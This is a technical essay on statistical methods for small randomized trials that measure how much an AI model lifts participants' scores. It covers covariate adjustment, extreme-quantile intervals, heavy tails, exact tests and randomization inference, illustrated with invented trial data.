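A covariate can make crossing four times as likely and still predict it weakly. If half of people have an 8 percent chance of crossing and the other half have a 2 percent chance, 92 percent of the first half still don't cross. Hammerschmied and colleagues point out that R² equals the average predicted probability among people who crossed minus the average among people who didn't. Here those averages are 6.8 and 4.9 percent, so R² is about 0.02. If only a tenth of people have any chance of crossing, with the same overall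 crossing rate, the averages are 50 and 2.6 percent, and R² is about 0.47.

The invented model B, which adds 50 points to the scores of a random 6 percent of people, is an even harder case. Suppose a skill test explains half of the variance in unaided scores. Adjusting for it would save 31 percent of the variance at a threshold of 30 points, near the median, but only 0.14 percent at the concern level of 70. Part of this decline occurs because scores that high are rare. Even if the AI had no effect, the test would explain 33 percent of the variance at the median, 20 percent at the 95th percentile and 12 percent at the 99th. The rest occurs because skill, which the test measures, doesn't predict whom model B helps.

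For model B, the AI arm contributes about 98 percent of the variance of the quantile effect at the 95th percentile, so the saving from covariate adjustment there is also close to half of R².

Covariates can predict outcomes well in both arms without improving the estimated treatment effect. Hammerschmied and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials of 500 people in which one covariate explained 26 percent of the variance in each arm. The covariate made the outcome more likely in one arm and less likely in the other, so the sum of the two probabilities was constant and adjustment did not improve the estimated difference at all. In an uplift trial, this could happen near the middle of the distribution if the AI let weak participants overtake strong ones. This problem matters little at a threshold that almost no control participant crosses.

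### When a noisy model makes the estimate worse

The savings above assume that the analyst knows the true probabilities. If a model trained on other people predicts ŝ instead of s, the saving becomes

variance saved = { Var[s(X)] − Var[ŝ(X) − s(X)] } / n

*High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* proves an exact counterpart for average effects when covariates and errors are normally distributed. Adjustment therefore hurts whenever the prediction errors vary more across people than the true probabilities do. With the 8-and-2 split, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so adjustment hurts if the model's errors have a larger standard deviation than that.

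The next table applies this formula to a trial with 100 people per arm and five folds, so each model trains on 80 people per arm. The figures are approximate changes in variance relative to the unadjusted estimate, and negative numbers mean that adjustment reduces the variance. The last column is an extreme case of overfitting, in which the model predicts each person's result by copying the result of one similar participant.

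| Chance of crossing | True probabilities known | Linear, one useful covariate | Linear, with nine useless covariates added | Copying one similar person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for half, 2% for half (AI arm only) | −1% | −0.3% | +6% | +48% |
| 32% for a tenth, 2% for the rest (AI arm only) | −9% | −6% | about 0 | +33% |
| 50% for a tenth, none for the rest (AI arm only) | −24% | −21% | −17% | +3% |
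| 70% for half, 30% for half (both arms) | −16% | −15% | −10% | +26% |

Linear regression does limited harm even when most of its covariates are useless. A flexible model can do much more harm, though a well-tuned one would do far less than the last column shows. With a large enough penalty, a penalized regression such as the lasso drops every covariate and returns the unadjusted estimate.

When crossings are rare, a rough condition for linear adjustment to help is

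expected crossers in the training data × (standard deviation of risk / average risk)² > number of covariates

With the 8-and-2 split, the squared ratio is (3/5)² = 0.36, so adjustment needs about three crossers per covariate to break even. With ten per covariate, it keeps about 70 percent of the possible saving. The number of crossers therefore limits what a model can learn, and adding participants helps only if it adds crossers.

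Five crossers are too few to search many covariates for predictors of crossing. Suppose an analyst records 20 independent yes-or-no traits for each participant, each present in half of people and none predictive of crossing. The chance that all five crossers match on at least one trait is still 72 percent. A rare trait shared by all five would be noticeable, but a more ordinary predictor would be indistinguishable from these chance matches.

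### Evidence from small trials

The best evidence on real trials comes from *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed 50 medical trials with 574 treatment-outcome comparisons. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3 percent for continuous outcomes and 4.6 percent for yes-or-no outcomes. Simple regression was generally more precise than machine-learning methods in small trials, and the methods performed similarly in large ones.

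Rare outcomes also caused one machine-learning method to return no result for 8 to 12 percent of the yes-or-no comparisons, depending on the covariates. Shao and colleagues explain that cross-fitting can leave a training set with no events. If two of 100 AI users cross the threshold and the analyst uses five equal folds, there is a 19 percent chance that both are in the same fold. The model for that fold is trained on the other four, so it would have no crossers to learn from.

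Automatic selection can work in very small trials if the covariates are strong. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials*, simulated trials with 50 participants and a continuous outcome. Their procedure used cross-validation to choose among the lasso and 32 linear regressions, one of which was the unadjusted analysis. When the true relationships were linear, it reduced the mean squared error by 71 percent, almost as much as a regression with exactly the right covariates (72 percent). When the relationships were curved, the reduction was 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for a fixed regression on three covariates. Coverage and false-positive rates stayed close to their intended levels.

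However, the equations in the linear simulation imply that covariates explained almost three-quarters of the variance. Covariates explain far less of the variance at a rare threshold, and the study measured only average effects.

To study effects on whole distributions, Oka and colleagues simulated trials with as few as 300 participants. Linear and logistic adjustment reduced errors and interval lengths by 13 to 25 percent for a continuous outcome, and coverage was slightly below 95 percent in the smaller trials. Neither Oka and colleagues nor Byambadalai and colleagues, who ran larger simulations, looked above the 90th percentile, so these studies don't show how adjustment performs for a 5 percent crossing rate in a trial of 100 or 200 people.

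In the Mongolian microcredit data, adjustment made estimates of the distribution function somewhat more precise, but Byambadalai and colleagues found no consistent gain in precision for the share of people within each narrow range of revenue. They attribute this to the small sample.

Better machine-learning models may eventually help. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to predict from small tables of data. In a simple scenario with 200 people and no cross-fitting, combining TabPFN with the kind of correction formula used for the adjusted distributions produced a 13.1 percent bias. Cross-fitting removed the excess bias. A pretrained network still has to learn from the trial's own crossers, so it can't overcome a shortage of them.

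Useless covariates may also affect false-positive rates. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) advises extra caution about them in trials with yes-or-no outcomes and at most 100 people. Those trials could stop early, unlike most uplift trials.

### Prediction scores from earlier data

A model trained on earlier trials can learn from many more crossers than the new trial will contain. The analyst freezes the model before the new trial's outcomes arrive and uses it to give each participant a score, such as a predicted probability of crossing. No participant's own outcome influences their score, so the analyst doesn't need to split the sample.

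*Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) analyzes the version usually used in medicine, which trains a model on past control patients and includes its prediction as a covariate in a linear regression. It proves that this reaches the best possible precision in large samples if the treatment effect is constant, the past patients resemble the new control arm, and the model improves with more data. A poor match between the past patients and the new control arm reduces the gain in precision but doesn't bias the estimate.

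Past control data are the wrong training data for predicting rare gains from AI. If hardly anyone crosses the threshold without the AI, those data contain almost no examples of people crossing it, and a model trained on them predicts unaided skill. The skill test had the same weakness with model B. The training data should come from people who used an AI model on a similar task.

Enough of those data may be hard to find. At a crossing rate of 5 percent, 1,000 earlier AI users would supply about 50 crossers, whereas a pilot with 20 users would supply about one. Pilot data are more useful for predicting partial progress, which more people achieve, although those who make early progress may not be the ones who finish. Pooling several trials would help if they recorded the same covariates. *Powering RCTs for marginal effects with GLMs using prognostic score adjustment* (2025) notes that the new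 trial's analysts need only the fitted model, not the earlier participants' individual records. This could let organizations share a model when they can't share sensitive trial data.

The score may also go out of date, because the people who gained most from an older AI model may not gain most from a new one. *Powering RCTs* found that adding even a completely unpredictive score to the usual covariates very rarely increased the variance. In a trial with only a few crossers, the analyst can use the score directly as the prediction, without fitting anything. This still reduces the variance if the score exaggerates the differences between people by less than a factor of two. Shrinking all scores halfway toward their average is safer. It keeps three-quarters of the variance reduction if the scores are right, and it increases the variance only if the variance of the scores' errors is more than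 three times that of the true probabilities.

Adjustment using historical data has the greatest advantage over learning from the trial alone when the trial is small. *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* (2023) shows that this advantage shrinks as the trial grows, because a model can learn the same relationships from a large trial's own data.

### A rule for choosing in advance

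Regulators usually ask for the covariates and the form of the model before a trial begins. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) suggests that trials could instead specify in advance the candidate covariates and the algorithm for selecting among them. For threshold-crossing rates, the algorithm can start from the total number of people in both arms who cross the threshold, or the number who don't if most people cross. Analysts can calculate this total before unblinding, and it doesn't reveal which arm did better.

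| Crossers in both arms together | Main analysis |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Unadjusted, or one frozen score from earlier data |
| 10 to 30 | Linear regression with one covariate per 10 crossers, in an order fixed beforehand |
| 30 to 100 | Cross-validation chooses among unadjusted, linear and lasso |
| More than 100 | The same, with boosted trees or a random forest added |

The boundaries are rough judgments based on the arithmetic above and on how poorly flexible models have performed in small trials. In a stratified trial, the "unadjusted" estimate is still weighted by stratum.

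For choices made by cross-validation, Zhou and colleagues recommend always including the unadjusted analysis among the candidates and selecting the one with the smallest estimated variance for the treatment effect. They advise using many folds, such as 20, so that each model trains on nearly all participants. The plan should also fix the random seed and the order of participants before splitting, and name the unadjusted estimate as the fallback if a model fails to run.

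Analysts should count the participants who actually crossed the threshold instead of relying on forecasts. Active Site's plan implied about 44 successes across both arms, enough to try the lasso, but the trial had nine, so under this rule analysts would have used the unadjusted estimate or adjusted for a single frozen score. The rule can also lead to different analyses within one trial. With 100 people per arm, about 100 participants fall on each side of the median, so analysts can report an adjusted estimate at the median and an unadjusted crossing rate at the top.

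## Where small samples and heavy tails break the usual intervals

When very few people cross a threshold, analysts should leave out most covariates, but that doesn't make the unadjusted interval reliable. The usual intervals rely on approximations that improve as a trial grows, and an uplift trial may have only a handful of scores at the top of the distribution.

### Too few people beyond the quantile

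With 100 people in an arm, only about one score lies above the 99th percentile. In a two-arm trial of the median size that Paskov and colleagues found, fewer than three people per arm would score above even the 95th. Estimates of the treatment effect at these quantiles depend heavily on where those few scores fall.

*Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) distinguishes three cases by the expected number of people beyond the quantile, which is n(1 − τ) for a high rank τ. If this number grows without limit as the trial grows, the estimate becomes approximately normal. If it approaches a fixed value such as five, the estimate does not become approximately normal, however large n is. If it shrinks toward zero, the data contain almost no information at that rank.

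The proofs behind the adjusted estimators, such as those by Jiang and colleagues, cover only ranks that stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1 as the trial grows. The 95th percentile meets that condition, but only because a large enough trial would have thousands of people above it.

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009), in *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, suggest having about 30 observations beyond the quantile for the usual intervals, though 15 to 20 sufficed in some of their experiments. Having 30 people above the quantile would require an arm of 300 for the 90th percentile, 600 for the 95th and 3,000 for the 99th. Even 30 may be too few when extreme scores are common. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) reproduces a simulation with 200 observations from a very heavy-tailed distribution. With 40 observations beyond the quantile,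 the normal approximation was still clearly worse than one designed for extremes, and the two became comparable at 60.

The same rule applies within subgroups, but more strictly, because only the subgroup's own members count. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val studied very low birthweights in a large set of US birth records. For most maternal characteristics, normal intervals were at most 15 percent narrower than intervals designed for extremes. For the 635 mothers without prenatal care, the normal intervals were only half as wide as the intervals designed for extremes.

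### Dividing by a small density

For an unadjusted quantile, the density formula for the standard error becomes

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the density at the quantile q. The next table applies it to an AI arm of 100 people using the invented model B, which transforms a random 6 percent of people. It uses the true density, which an analyst would not know.

| Rank | True score | Expected people above | Expected people per point of score | Standard error |
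|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30.8 | 50 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 90th percentile | 47.2 | 10 | 0.85 | 3.5 |
| 94th percentile | 59.9 | 6 | 0.07 | 32 |
| 95th percentile | 70.3 | 5 | 0.15 | 14 |
| 99th percentile | 89.7 | 1 | 0.15 | 6.6 |

The standard error is largest at the 94th percentile because it falls in the gap between ordinary and transformed participants, where there are hardly any scores.

Adding one person can make an estimate jump across such a gap. Suppose 95 of the 100 people have ordinary scores, the highest of which is 55, and the other five score 68, 75, 80, 85 and 92. Exactly 95 percent of people score 55 or less, so the estimated 95th percentile is 55. If a participant who scores 77 is added, only 94.1 percent score 55 or less, and the estimate jumps to 68. The share of people scoring above 70 rises only from 4 to 5 percent.

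Because of this gap, estimates from repeated trials form two clusters. The estimated 95th percentile falls among the transformed participants if the arm contains at least six of them, and otherwise usually falls among the ordinary ones. The table compares the true distribution of the estimate with the normal approximation.

| Estimated 95th percentile | Share of trials, normal approximation | Share of trials, true |
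|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 | 6% | 19% |
| 60 to 65 | 12% | 6% |
| 70 to 75 | 14% | 16% |
| Above 90 | 9% | under 0.1% |

In 44 percent of trials, the estimate is below 60, more than 10 points under the true value. The estimates average about 64, so the estimator is also biased downward.

The formula can err in either direction. At the 94th percentile, the estimate's true standard deviation is about 11 points, a third of what the formula gives, because the estimate can jump across the gap but rarely goes far beyond it. At the 95th percentile, the true standard deviation is about 12 points, close to the formula's 14, but an interval of 1.96 standard errors still has the wrong shape.

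In practice, the analyst must also estimate the density, and the estimate depends on how wide a range of scores around the quantile they use. In the example with 101 people, one person scores within 5 points of the estimated quantile of 68, which gives a standard error of 22. Three people score within 10 points, which gives a standard error of 15, and the data don't show which range is right.

### Crossing rates with few crossers

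Threshold-crossing rates don't require a density, but the normal approximation can still fail. The textbook interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 100 people and a true crossing rate of 5 percent, this nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate in 88 percent of trials. With a true rate of 1 percent, it contains the true rate in only 63 percent.

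When the true rate is 1 percent, most of the intervals that miss it come from trials in which nobody crosses the threshold. The estimated standard error is then zero and the interval contains only zero. When the observed count is low but not zero, the estimated standard error is still too small, so the interval is narrowest in the trials that most underestimate the rate. Exact intervals avoid this problem.

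### Why the bootstrap does not help

The ordinary bootstrap draws participants from the trial at random, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size. It repeats this many times and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to measure uncertainty. This works when the estimate depends on many people's scores, because the observed scores represent the population well.

At the extremes, bootstrap resamples don't vary the way new trials would. In an arm of 100 people, the highest score in a resample matches the highest score in the original data 63 percent of the time, whereas a new trial with finely graded scores would almost never repeat it exactly. The bootstrapped 99th percentile is one of the five highest observed scores in 96 percent of resamples, and it can never exceed the highest, even though a new trial might well produce a higher score. Peter Bickel and David Freedman proved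 in 1981 that the ordinary bootstrap fails for extreme quantiles even as the sample grows.

The bootstrap is also unreliable when there is a gap in the scores. With model B, the true chance that the estimated 95th percentile lands in the transformed group is about 56 percent. The bootstrap estimate of that chance is about 8 percent if the observed arm contains three transformed people, 38 percent if it contains five, and 82 percent if it contains eight. All three counts are quite likely in an arm of 100, so the bootstrap estimate depends mostly on how many transformed people happened to be in the original sample.

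The multiplier bootstrap of Byambadalai and colleagues doesn't resample participants, but it has a similar weakness. Their proof that it works for quantile effects assumes that a small change in the distribution function causes a proportionately small change in the quantile. The jump from 55 to 68 shows how badly this assumption can fail in a small arm. Since the method doesn't retrain the classifiers, its draws also don't capture how much the estimate would vary if the classifiers had been trained on other participants. This variation is negligible in large trials but may not be when there are only a few crossers.

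### Cross-fitting with 40 people per arm

In a small arm, cross-fitting often leaves a classifier with no crossers in its training data. With 40 people in the arm, five folds and a true crossing rate of 5 percent, this happens to at least one of the five classifiers in 45 percent of trials. That figure includes trials in which nobody crosses.

Such a classifier may fail to run, or it may predict a zero chance of crossing for everyone in the fold, including anyone who did cross. In the other folds, with one crosser in the training data and ten covariates, some combination of covariates will usually separate that person perfectly from everyone else. An unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution. Its coefficients keep growing until the software stops, and its predictions approach 0 or 1.

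The convergence rate that Byambadalai and colleagues require, n^(−1/4), describes how a classifier's error must shrink as trials become ever larger, so no comparison at a single sample size can show whether a classifier meets it. For 80 participants, n^(−1/4) equals 0.33. Suppose half of people have an 8 percent chance of crossing and half have a 2 percent chance. A classifier that predicts zero for everyone has a typical error of only 0.06, well below 0.33, but it would fail the condition because its error never shrinks as the sample grows.

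Random assignment still protects the adjusted estimate from large bias, but the analyst can no longer be sure that the estimate is approximately normally distributed or that its standard error is accurate.

### Heavy tails

Heavy tails cause a separate problem, which can persist even in large trials. They are most likely when the outcome has no upper limit, such as how much a participant produces or earns. Scores on a rubric capped at 100 have finite variance, although a few high scores can still dominate it, as they do with model B.

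A standard example is the Pareto distribution. Suppose everyone scores at least 10, and the chance of scoring above y is

P(Y > y) = (10/y)^1.5

The mean is 30, the median is 15.9, and 5.4 percent of people score above 70. The variance is infinite, so the sample standard deviation doesn't converge as the trial grows.

One person in 1,000 scores above 1,000. An arm of 100 has a 10 percent chance of including at least one such person, whose score contributes at least 10 points to the arm's mean. The highest score in a typical arm is about 276. Replacing it with 1,000 would raise the mean by 7 points but would not change the median, the 95th percentile or the share of people above 70.

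With 100 people, the standard error is 1.1 points for the median, 2.9 points for the 75th percentile and 2.3 percentage points for the share above 70. Quadrupling the number of participants halves all three. The typical error of the mean falls by only 37 percent, because it shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

Heavy tails also make the standard test insensitive to the large gains it should detect. If one AI user's score x is far larger than everyone else's, it adds about x/n to the difference in means but also raises the standard error to about x/n. The ratio of the two therefore approaches 1 as x grows, well below the 1.96 needed for significance.

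*Treatment effect estimation under covariate-adaptive randomization with heavy-tailed outcomes* (2024) points out that the usual theory requires outcomes with finite variance. Its examples of outcomes that often have heavy tails are customer payments and the CD4 counts of HIV patients.

Heavy tails can make the difference in means much less precise than the difference in medians. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Athey, Bickel and colleagues, 2021) reports simulated trials with 10,000 people per arm, no treatment effect, and outcomes from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Across simulations, the difference in means had a standard deviation of 127, compared with 0.022 for the difference in medians. With normal outcomes, the difference in means was slightly more precise (0.014 against 0.018). With real data on house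 prices, which have milder tails than the Cauchy distribution, the standard deviation of the difference in means was about 50 percent larger than that of the difference in medians.

Athey and colleagues also propose a more efficient estimator, a weighted average of the quantile effects that gives more weight to ranks where the data are informative. It is efficient if the effect is the same at every rank, as in model A, but that is the wrong assumption when looking for rare large gains. For Cauchy outcomes, with weights that average 1, the ideal weight is 4 at the median and about −0.09 at the 95th percentile, so a gain at the 95th percentile would slightly lower the estimated effect.

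The same paper tests what happens when the assumption fails, using simulations based on hospital spending for pneumonia patients. One version of the efficient estimator had a standard deviation of $682, compared with $4,567 for the difference in means, but its 95 percent intervals contained the true difference in means only 1 percent of the time. The researchers note that the estimator still measures a weighted average of quantile effects, which may be useful in itself. But in an uplift trial, that average could leave out the people who matter most. Capping the highest scores, another common response to heavy tails, has a similar drawback.

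The highest quantiles remain difficult to estimate. If k people lie beyond the quantile and the tail is heavy, the theory that Chernozhukov and colleagues review implies that, in large samples,

estimated quantile / true quantile ≈ (k/Γ)^ξ

Here Γ is the sum of k independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, and ξ measures how heavy the tail is (2/3 in the Pareto example). With k = 5, the ratio lies between 0.62 and 2.1 in 95 percent of samples, so the estimate is much more likely to be far too high than a symmetric interval would suggest. With k = 30, the range narrows to between 0.80 and 1.30. Some methods extrapolate from less extreme scores, but Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, point out that existing versions can give a different effect if the analyst adds the same constant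 to every score.

### Warning signs to check

Analysts can run four checks before relying on an interval. If any of them fails, they should use a method designed for few participants.

Analysts should first count the people above the estimated quantile in each arm, or the people on each side of a threshold. Fewer than about 15 is a clear warning, and fewer than 30 calls for caution. A plot of the individual scores will show whether the quantile lies in or near a gap. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val recommend computing both a normal interval and one designed for extremes, because a large difference between them suggests the normal one is unreliable.

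The next check is the range of predictions in each fold and the number of crossers in each training set. Predictions of exactly 0 for a whole fold usually mean the training set had no crossers. Predictions near 1 for a rare outcome suggest the classifier has overfit to a few people. With 40 people per arm, if one control participant's predicted chance of crossing with the AI changes from 0 to 1, the AI arm's adjusted crossing rate rises by 1.25 percentage points, even though nobody's score has changed.

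Analysts should also repeat the cross-fitting with perhaps 20 random splits. In a large trial, the split makes almost no difference. If the estimates vary by a sizable fraction of the standard error, or if a result is significant with some splits but not others, the trial is too small for that classifier. The analysis plan should fix how many splits to run and how to combine their results, so that nobody can pick the most favorable split.

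Finally, they should drop each participant in turn and recalculate the estimate. In the example with 101 people, removing any one of the six high scorers moves the 95th percentile from 68 back to 55, while removing an ordinary participant leaves it at 68. Some sensitivity is normal for a rare outcome. If k people in an arm cross the threshold, dropping one of them changes the crossing rate by about 1/√k standard errors, which is 0.45 when k is 5 and 0.25 when k is 16. A change of more than a quarter of a standard error is therefore a warning similar to having fewer than about 15 people beyond the quantile.

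## Methods that remain valid with few participants

When an interval fails those checks, analysts should use methods that rely less on approximation, starting with the ones that assume least. Exact tests, order-statistic intervals and randomization inference have guarantees that hold at any sample size. Analysts can answer additional questions with extreme value methods and Bayesian models, but only if further assumptions about the data are right.

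### Exact tests for threshold-crossing counts

Suppose 5 of 100 AI users cross the threshold. The exact 95 percent interval for the true crossing rate runs from 1.6 to 11.3 percent. If the true rate were 1.6 percent, five or more people would cross in only 2.5 percent of trials, and if it were 11.3 percent, five or fewer would cross in only 2.5 percent.

The calculation also works when no participant crosses the concern level. If none of 12 people do, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the crossing rate is the value r that solves (1 − r)¹² = 0.05, which is 22 percent. That result is therefore compatible with a model that takes more than one user in five past the concern level. If none of 100 people cross, the limit is 3 percent.

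Fisher's exact test compares the two arms. If the AI had no effect, the same people would cross whichever arm they were in, and only the lottery would decide how many of them had the AI. With 5 crossings among 100 AI users and none among 100 controls, the chance that all five would land in the AI arm is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) = 0.030

This p-value is one-sided, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.06. In a stratified trial, the analyst counts only the assignments that the stratified randomization could have produced.

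George Barnard proposed a more powerful test than Fisher's in 1945. Suppose a trial has three people per arm, and all three AI users but no controls cross the threshold. Fisher's test takes the total of three crossers as given. Random assignment would put all three in the AI arm once in 20 times, so p = 0.05. Barnard's test treats every participant as an independent draw from a population with an unknown crossing rate r. The chance of this result is r³(1 − r)³, which is at most 1/64, so p = 0.016.

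For 5 crossings of 100 against 0 of 100, Barnard's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.01 if the analyst ranks possible results by the usual z-statistic. The difference is then significant in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, whereas Fisher's test requires six crossings against none. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* reports that fixing the total number of crossings loses up to 26 percent of the information. *A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* computed power over every possible table and found Fisher's test the least powerful of five and Barnard's the second least powerful. The other three included approximate tests, which can reject a true null hypothesis too often.

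Barnard's test gains its extra power by assuming that participants are random draws from a population. In the six-person trial, if the same three people would cross the threshold in either arm, random assignment would put all three in the AI arm with probability 1 in 20, rather than the 1 in 64 given by Barnard's test. Most uplift trials use convenience samples, so Fisher's test is the safer main analysis and Barnard's is a reasonable secondary one.

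*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) recommends intervals with equal error probability at each end, and Fisher's test when speed matters. For more power, it recommends a relative of Barnard's test that ranks possible results by the mid-p, a modified Fisher p-value that counts only half the probability of the observed result. The mid-p is 0.015 in the example with 100 people per arm. Used on its own, the mid-p often approximates the more powerful tests well, but it doesn't guarantee the error rate.

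Small counts can also produce results that look like mistakes. Standard functions in R and SAS calculate Fisher's two-sided p-value by one method and the interval by another, so one can indicate significance when the other does not. Fay and Hunsberger also give an example in which 5 of 9 people succeed in one group and 7 of 7 in the other, and one valid test gives p = 0.0496. Adding another successful participant to the better group raises the p-value to 0.0510. Analysts should therefore name the exact test and the matching interval in their plan.

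### Intervals from sorted scores

A similar argument gives an interval for a quantile without a density estimate. Each person drawn at random has a 5 percent chance of scoring above the true 95th percentile, so the number who do follows a binomial distribution. The analyst can use that distribution to choose two order statistics, which are scores at particular positions in the sorted list, that are likely to enclose the quantile.

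With 12 people, the interval from the 3rd-lowest to the 10th-lowest score contains the true median in at least 96 percent of samples. With 100 people, the interval from the 11th-highest to the highest score contains the true 95th percentile in at least 98 percent of samples. For the invented model B, this second interval typically runs from about 46 to 92, whereas the normal approximation gave 46 to 84.

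The interval can't extend above the highest score unless it extends to infinity. If n people take part, there is a 0.95ⁿ chance that they all score below the true 95th percentile, which makes even the highest score too low to be an upper limit. With 58 people, that chance is 5.1 percent, so a finite one-sided 95 percent upper limit requires at least 59. The table gives the minimum number of people for other ranks.

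| Quantile | People needed for a one-sided 95% upper limit | People needed for a two-sided 95% interval | People needed in each arm for a 95% interval for the quantile effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 90th percentile | 29 | 36 | 42 |
| 95th percentile | 59 | 72 | 86 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 368 | 437 |

The last column assumes that the analyst combines a 97.5 percent interval from each arm, as in the inverted bands. An uplift trial of the median size, 55 people per arm, is too small to give a finite upper limit on the 95th percentile. If the rubric has a maximum score, that score is still an upper limit, but it comes from the scale rather than the data.

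These intervals assume that participants are random draws from the population of interest, and they don't use covariates. They remain valid for heavy-tailed scores, and tied scores only make them more conservative.

### Randomization inference for individual gains

Neither method so far shows how many participants gained a lot. The bounds from the two distributions alone limit that number, but they ignore sampling error. In *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) developed an exact lower confidence limit for that number. Their method assumes only that the lottery was fair and that one person's assignment didn't affect another's score.

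Take an invented trial with eight people per arm:

- control scores: 14, 19, 23, 26, 29, 32, 36, 41
- AI scores: 28, 33, 64, 68, 75, 79, 84, 91

The analyst wants to know how many AI users gained more than 20 points. The steps are:

1. Suppose that at most j AI users gained more than 20 points, starting with j = 0.
2. Work out the lowest unaided scores this allows. The j people with large gains could have gained any amount, so take the j highest-scoring AI users and place them below everyone else. The others gained at most 20 points, so subtract 20 from each of their scores.
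3. Measure how far the AI arm still outranks the control arm.
4. Calculate how many of the 12,870 ways to divide 16 people into two groups of eight would give a result at least as large. That share is the p-value.
5. If it is 0.05 or less, reject the supposition, increase j by one and repeat.

For j = 0, the AI users' scores become 8, 13, 44, 48, 55, 59, 64 and 71. Six of them are still higher than every control score. If nobody had gained more than 20 points, the AI users' unaided scores would be at least this high, so the lottery would have had to put unusually many strong participants in the AI arm.

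Step 3 needs a test statistic. Caughey and colleagues favor one by W. Robert Stephenson, which is the number of possible groups of s participants in which an AI user has the highest score. Larger values of s give more weight to the top scores. With s = 6, there are 8,008 possible groups.

| Supposed number who gained more than 20 points | AI users placed at the bottom | Groups of six led by an AI user | p-value |
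|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 7,798 | 0.003 |
| At most 1 | 91 | 7,546 | 0.013 |
| At most 2 | 91, 84 | 7,084 | 0.041 |
| At most 3 | 91, 84, 79 | 6,292 | 0.12 |

The analyst rejects "at most 2" but not "at most 3", so with 95 percent confidence, at least three of the eight AI users gained more than 20 points.

The method places the top scorers at the bottom because this is the worst case for finding an effect. If the AI arm still ranks improbably high in that case, it would also do so in every other case that fits the supposition. Because the calculation uses only ranks, replacing the score of 91 with 9,100 would not change the result. The analyst can repeat the calculation for gains above 0, 10 or 30 points, and all the limits hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence, without correction for multiple tests.

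In one application, Caughey and colleagues compared 20 workers exposed to benzene with 20 matched controls, treating exposure as if it were random. They concluded with 90 percent confidence that exposure would increase one kind of chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40, and by at least 5 percentage points in at least 9.

### Improvements and the choice of statistic

The original method gives a limit for everyone in the trial, which would be three of 16 in the example. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) showed that the limit holds for the treated people alone. In an education experiment with 233 participants, the original method showed that at least 88 of the 233 (38 percent) benefited. Under Chen and Li's result, the same calculation shows that at least 88 of the 164 treated participants (54 percent) benefited, which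 is a much stronger finding.

Chen and Li offer two ways to extend the result from the treated group to all participants. The first method repeats the analysis for the controls, to estimate how many of them would have gained, and combines the two results. The second uses only the treated group and allows for the chance that random assignment put too many of the people who gain most in that group. In the education data, both methods raised the 90 percent lower limit for the third quartile of individual gains from 6.67 to 10 points. The second method can be better when the treated group's scores have heavier tails than the controls' scores. When Chen and Li tripled the spread of the treated group's scores, they could conclude that at least 70 people benefited using the second method, compared with 54 using the first.

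The choice of test statistic can matter more than either improvement. In the 16-person example, the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic gives a p-value just above 0.05 for the hypothesis of "none", so its lower limit is zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the arms' distribution functions, gives a lower limit of two.

Du and Li (2026), in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, proved that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version is the best possible in very large trials, in the sense that its limits become at least as tight as the bounds from the true distributions. They also found a simple formula for it. The lower limit on the share of AI users who gained more than c is

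largest value, over all y, of [share of controls scoring at most y − share of AI users scoring at most y + c] − critical value

With 100 people per arm, the critical value is about 17 percentage points. For model B and gains above 20 points, the true gap is only 3.5 percentage points, so the limit would normally be zero. Each arm would need about 2,400 people for the critical value to fall below 3.5 percentage points.

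Stephenson's statistic can also fail when only a few participants benefit. Caughey and colleagues found s = 10 a good choice in simulations where effects varied across all participants. But suppose model B helps six of 100 AI users. Subtracting 20 points from every AI user's score also pushes the other 94 well below the controls. An AI user then has the highest score in only about 29 percent of groups of ten, compared with 50 percent by chance, and the limit is zero.

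A statistic based only on the highest scores does better, such as the number of AI users who outscore every control. If all six still outscore every control after the subtraction, the p-values are 0.014 for "none", 0.030 for "at most 1" and 0.061 for "at most 2", so at the 5% level we can conclude that at least two people gained more than 20 points. However, a single control participant with an extremely high score would ruin this result, just as outliers do for Stephenson's statistic when s is very large.

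Analysts must choose the statistic before seeing the results. If they don't know how large the group might be, they can use the method in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026), which combines several rank statistics. The combined test keeps the exact guarantee, and its power is close to or better than that of the best single statistic. In a trial of teacher training, it indicated that about half of the treated teachers benefited, while a single statistic could suggest that only a small minority did.

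These methods need scores with few ties. Chen and Li caution that with pass/fail outcomes the result can depend on how the software breaks ties, so Fisher's test is the better choice for such outcomes.

### Adding covariates safely

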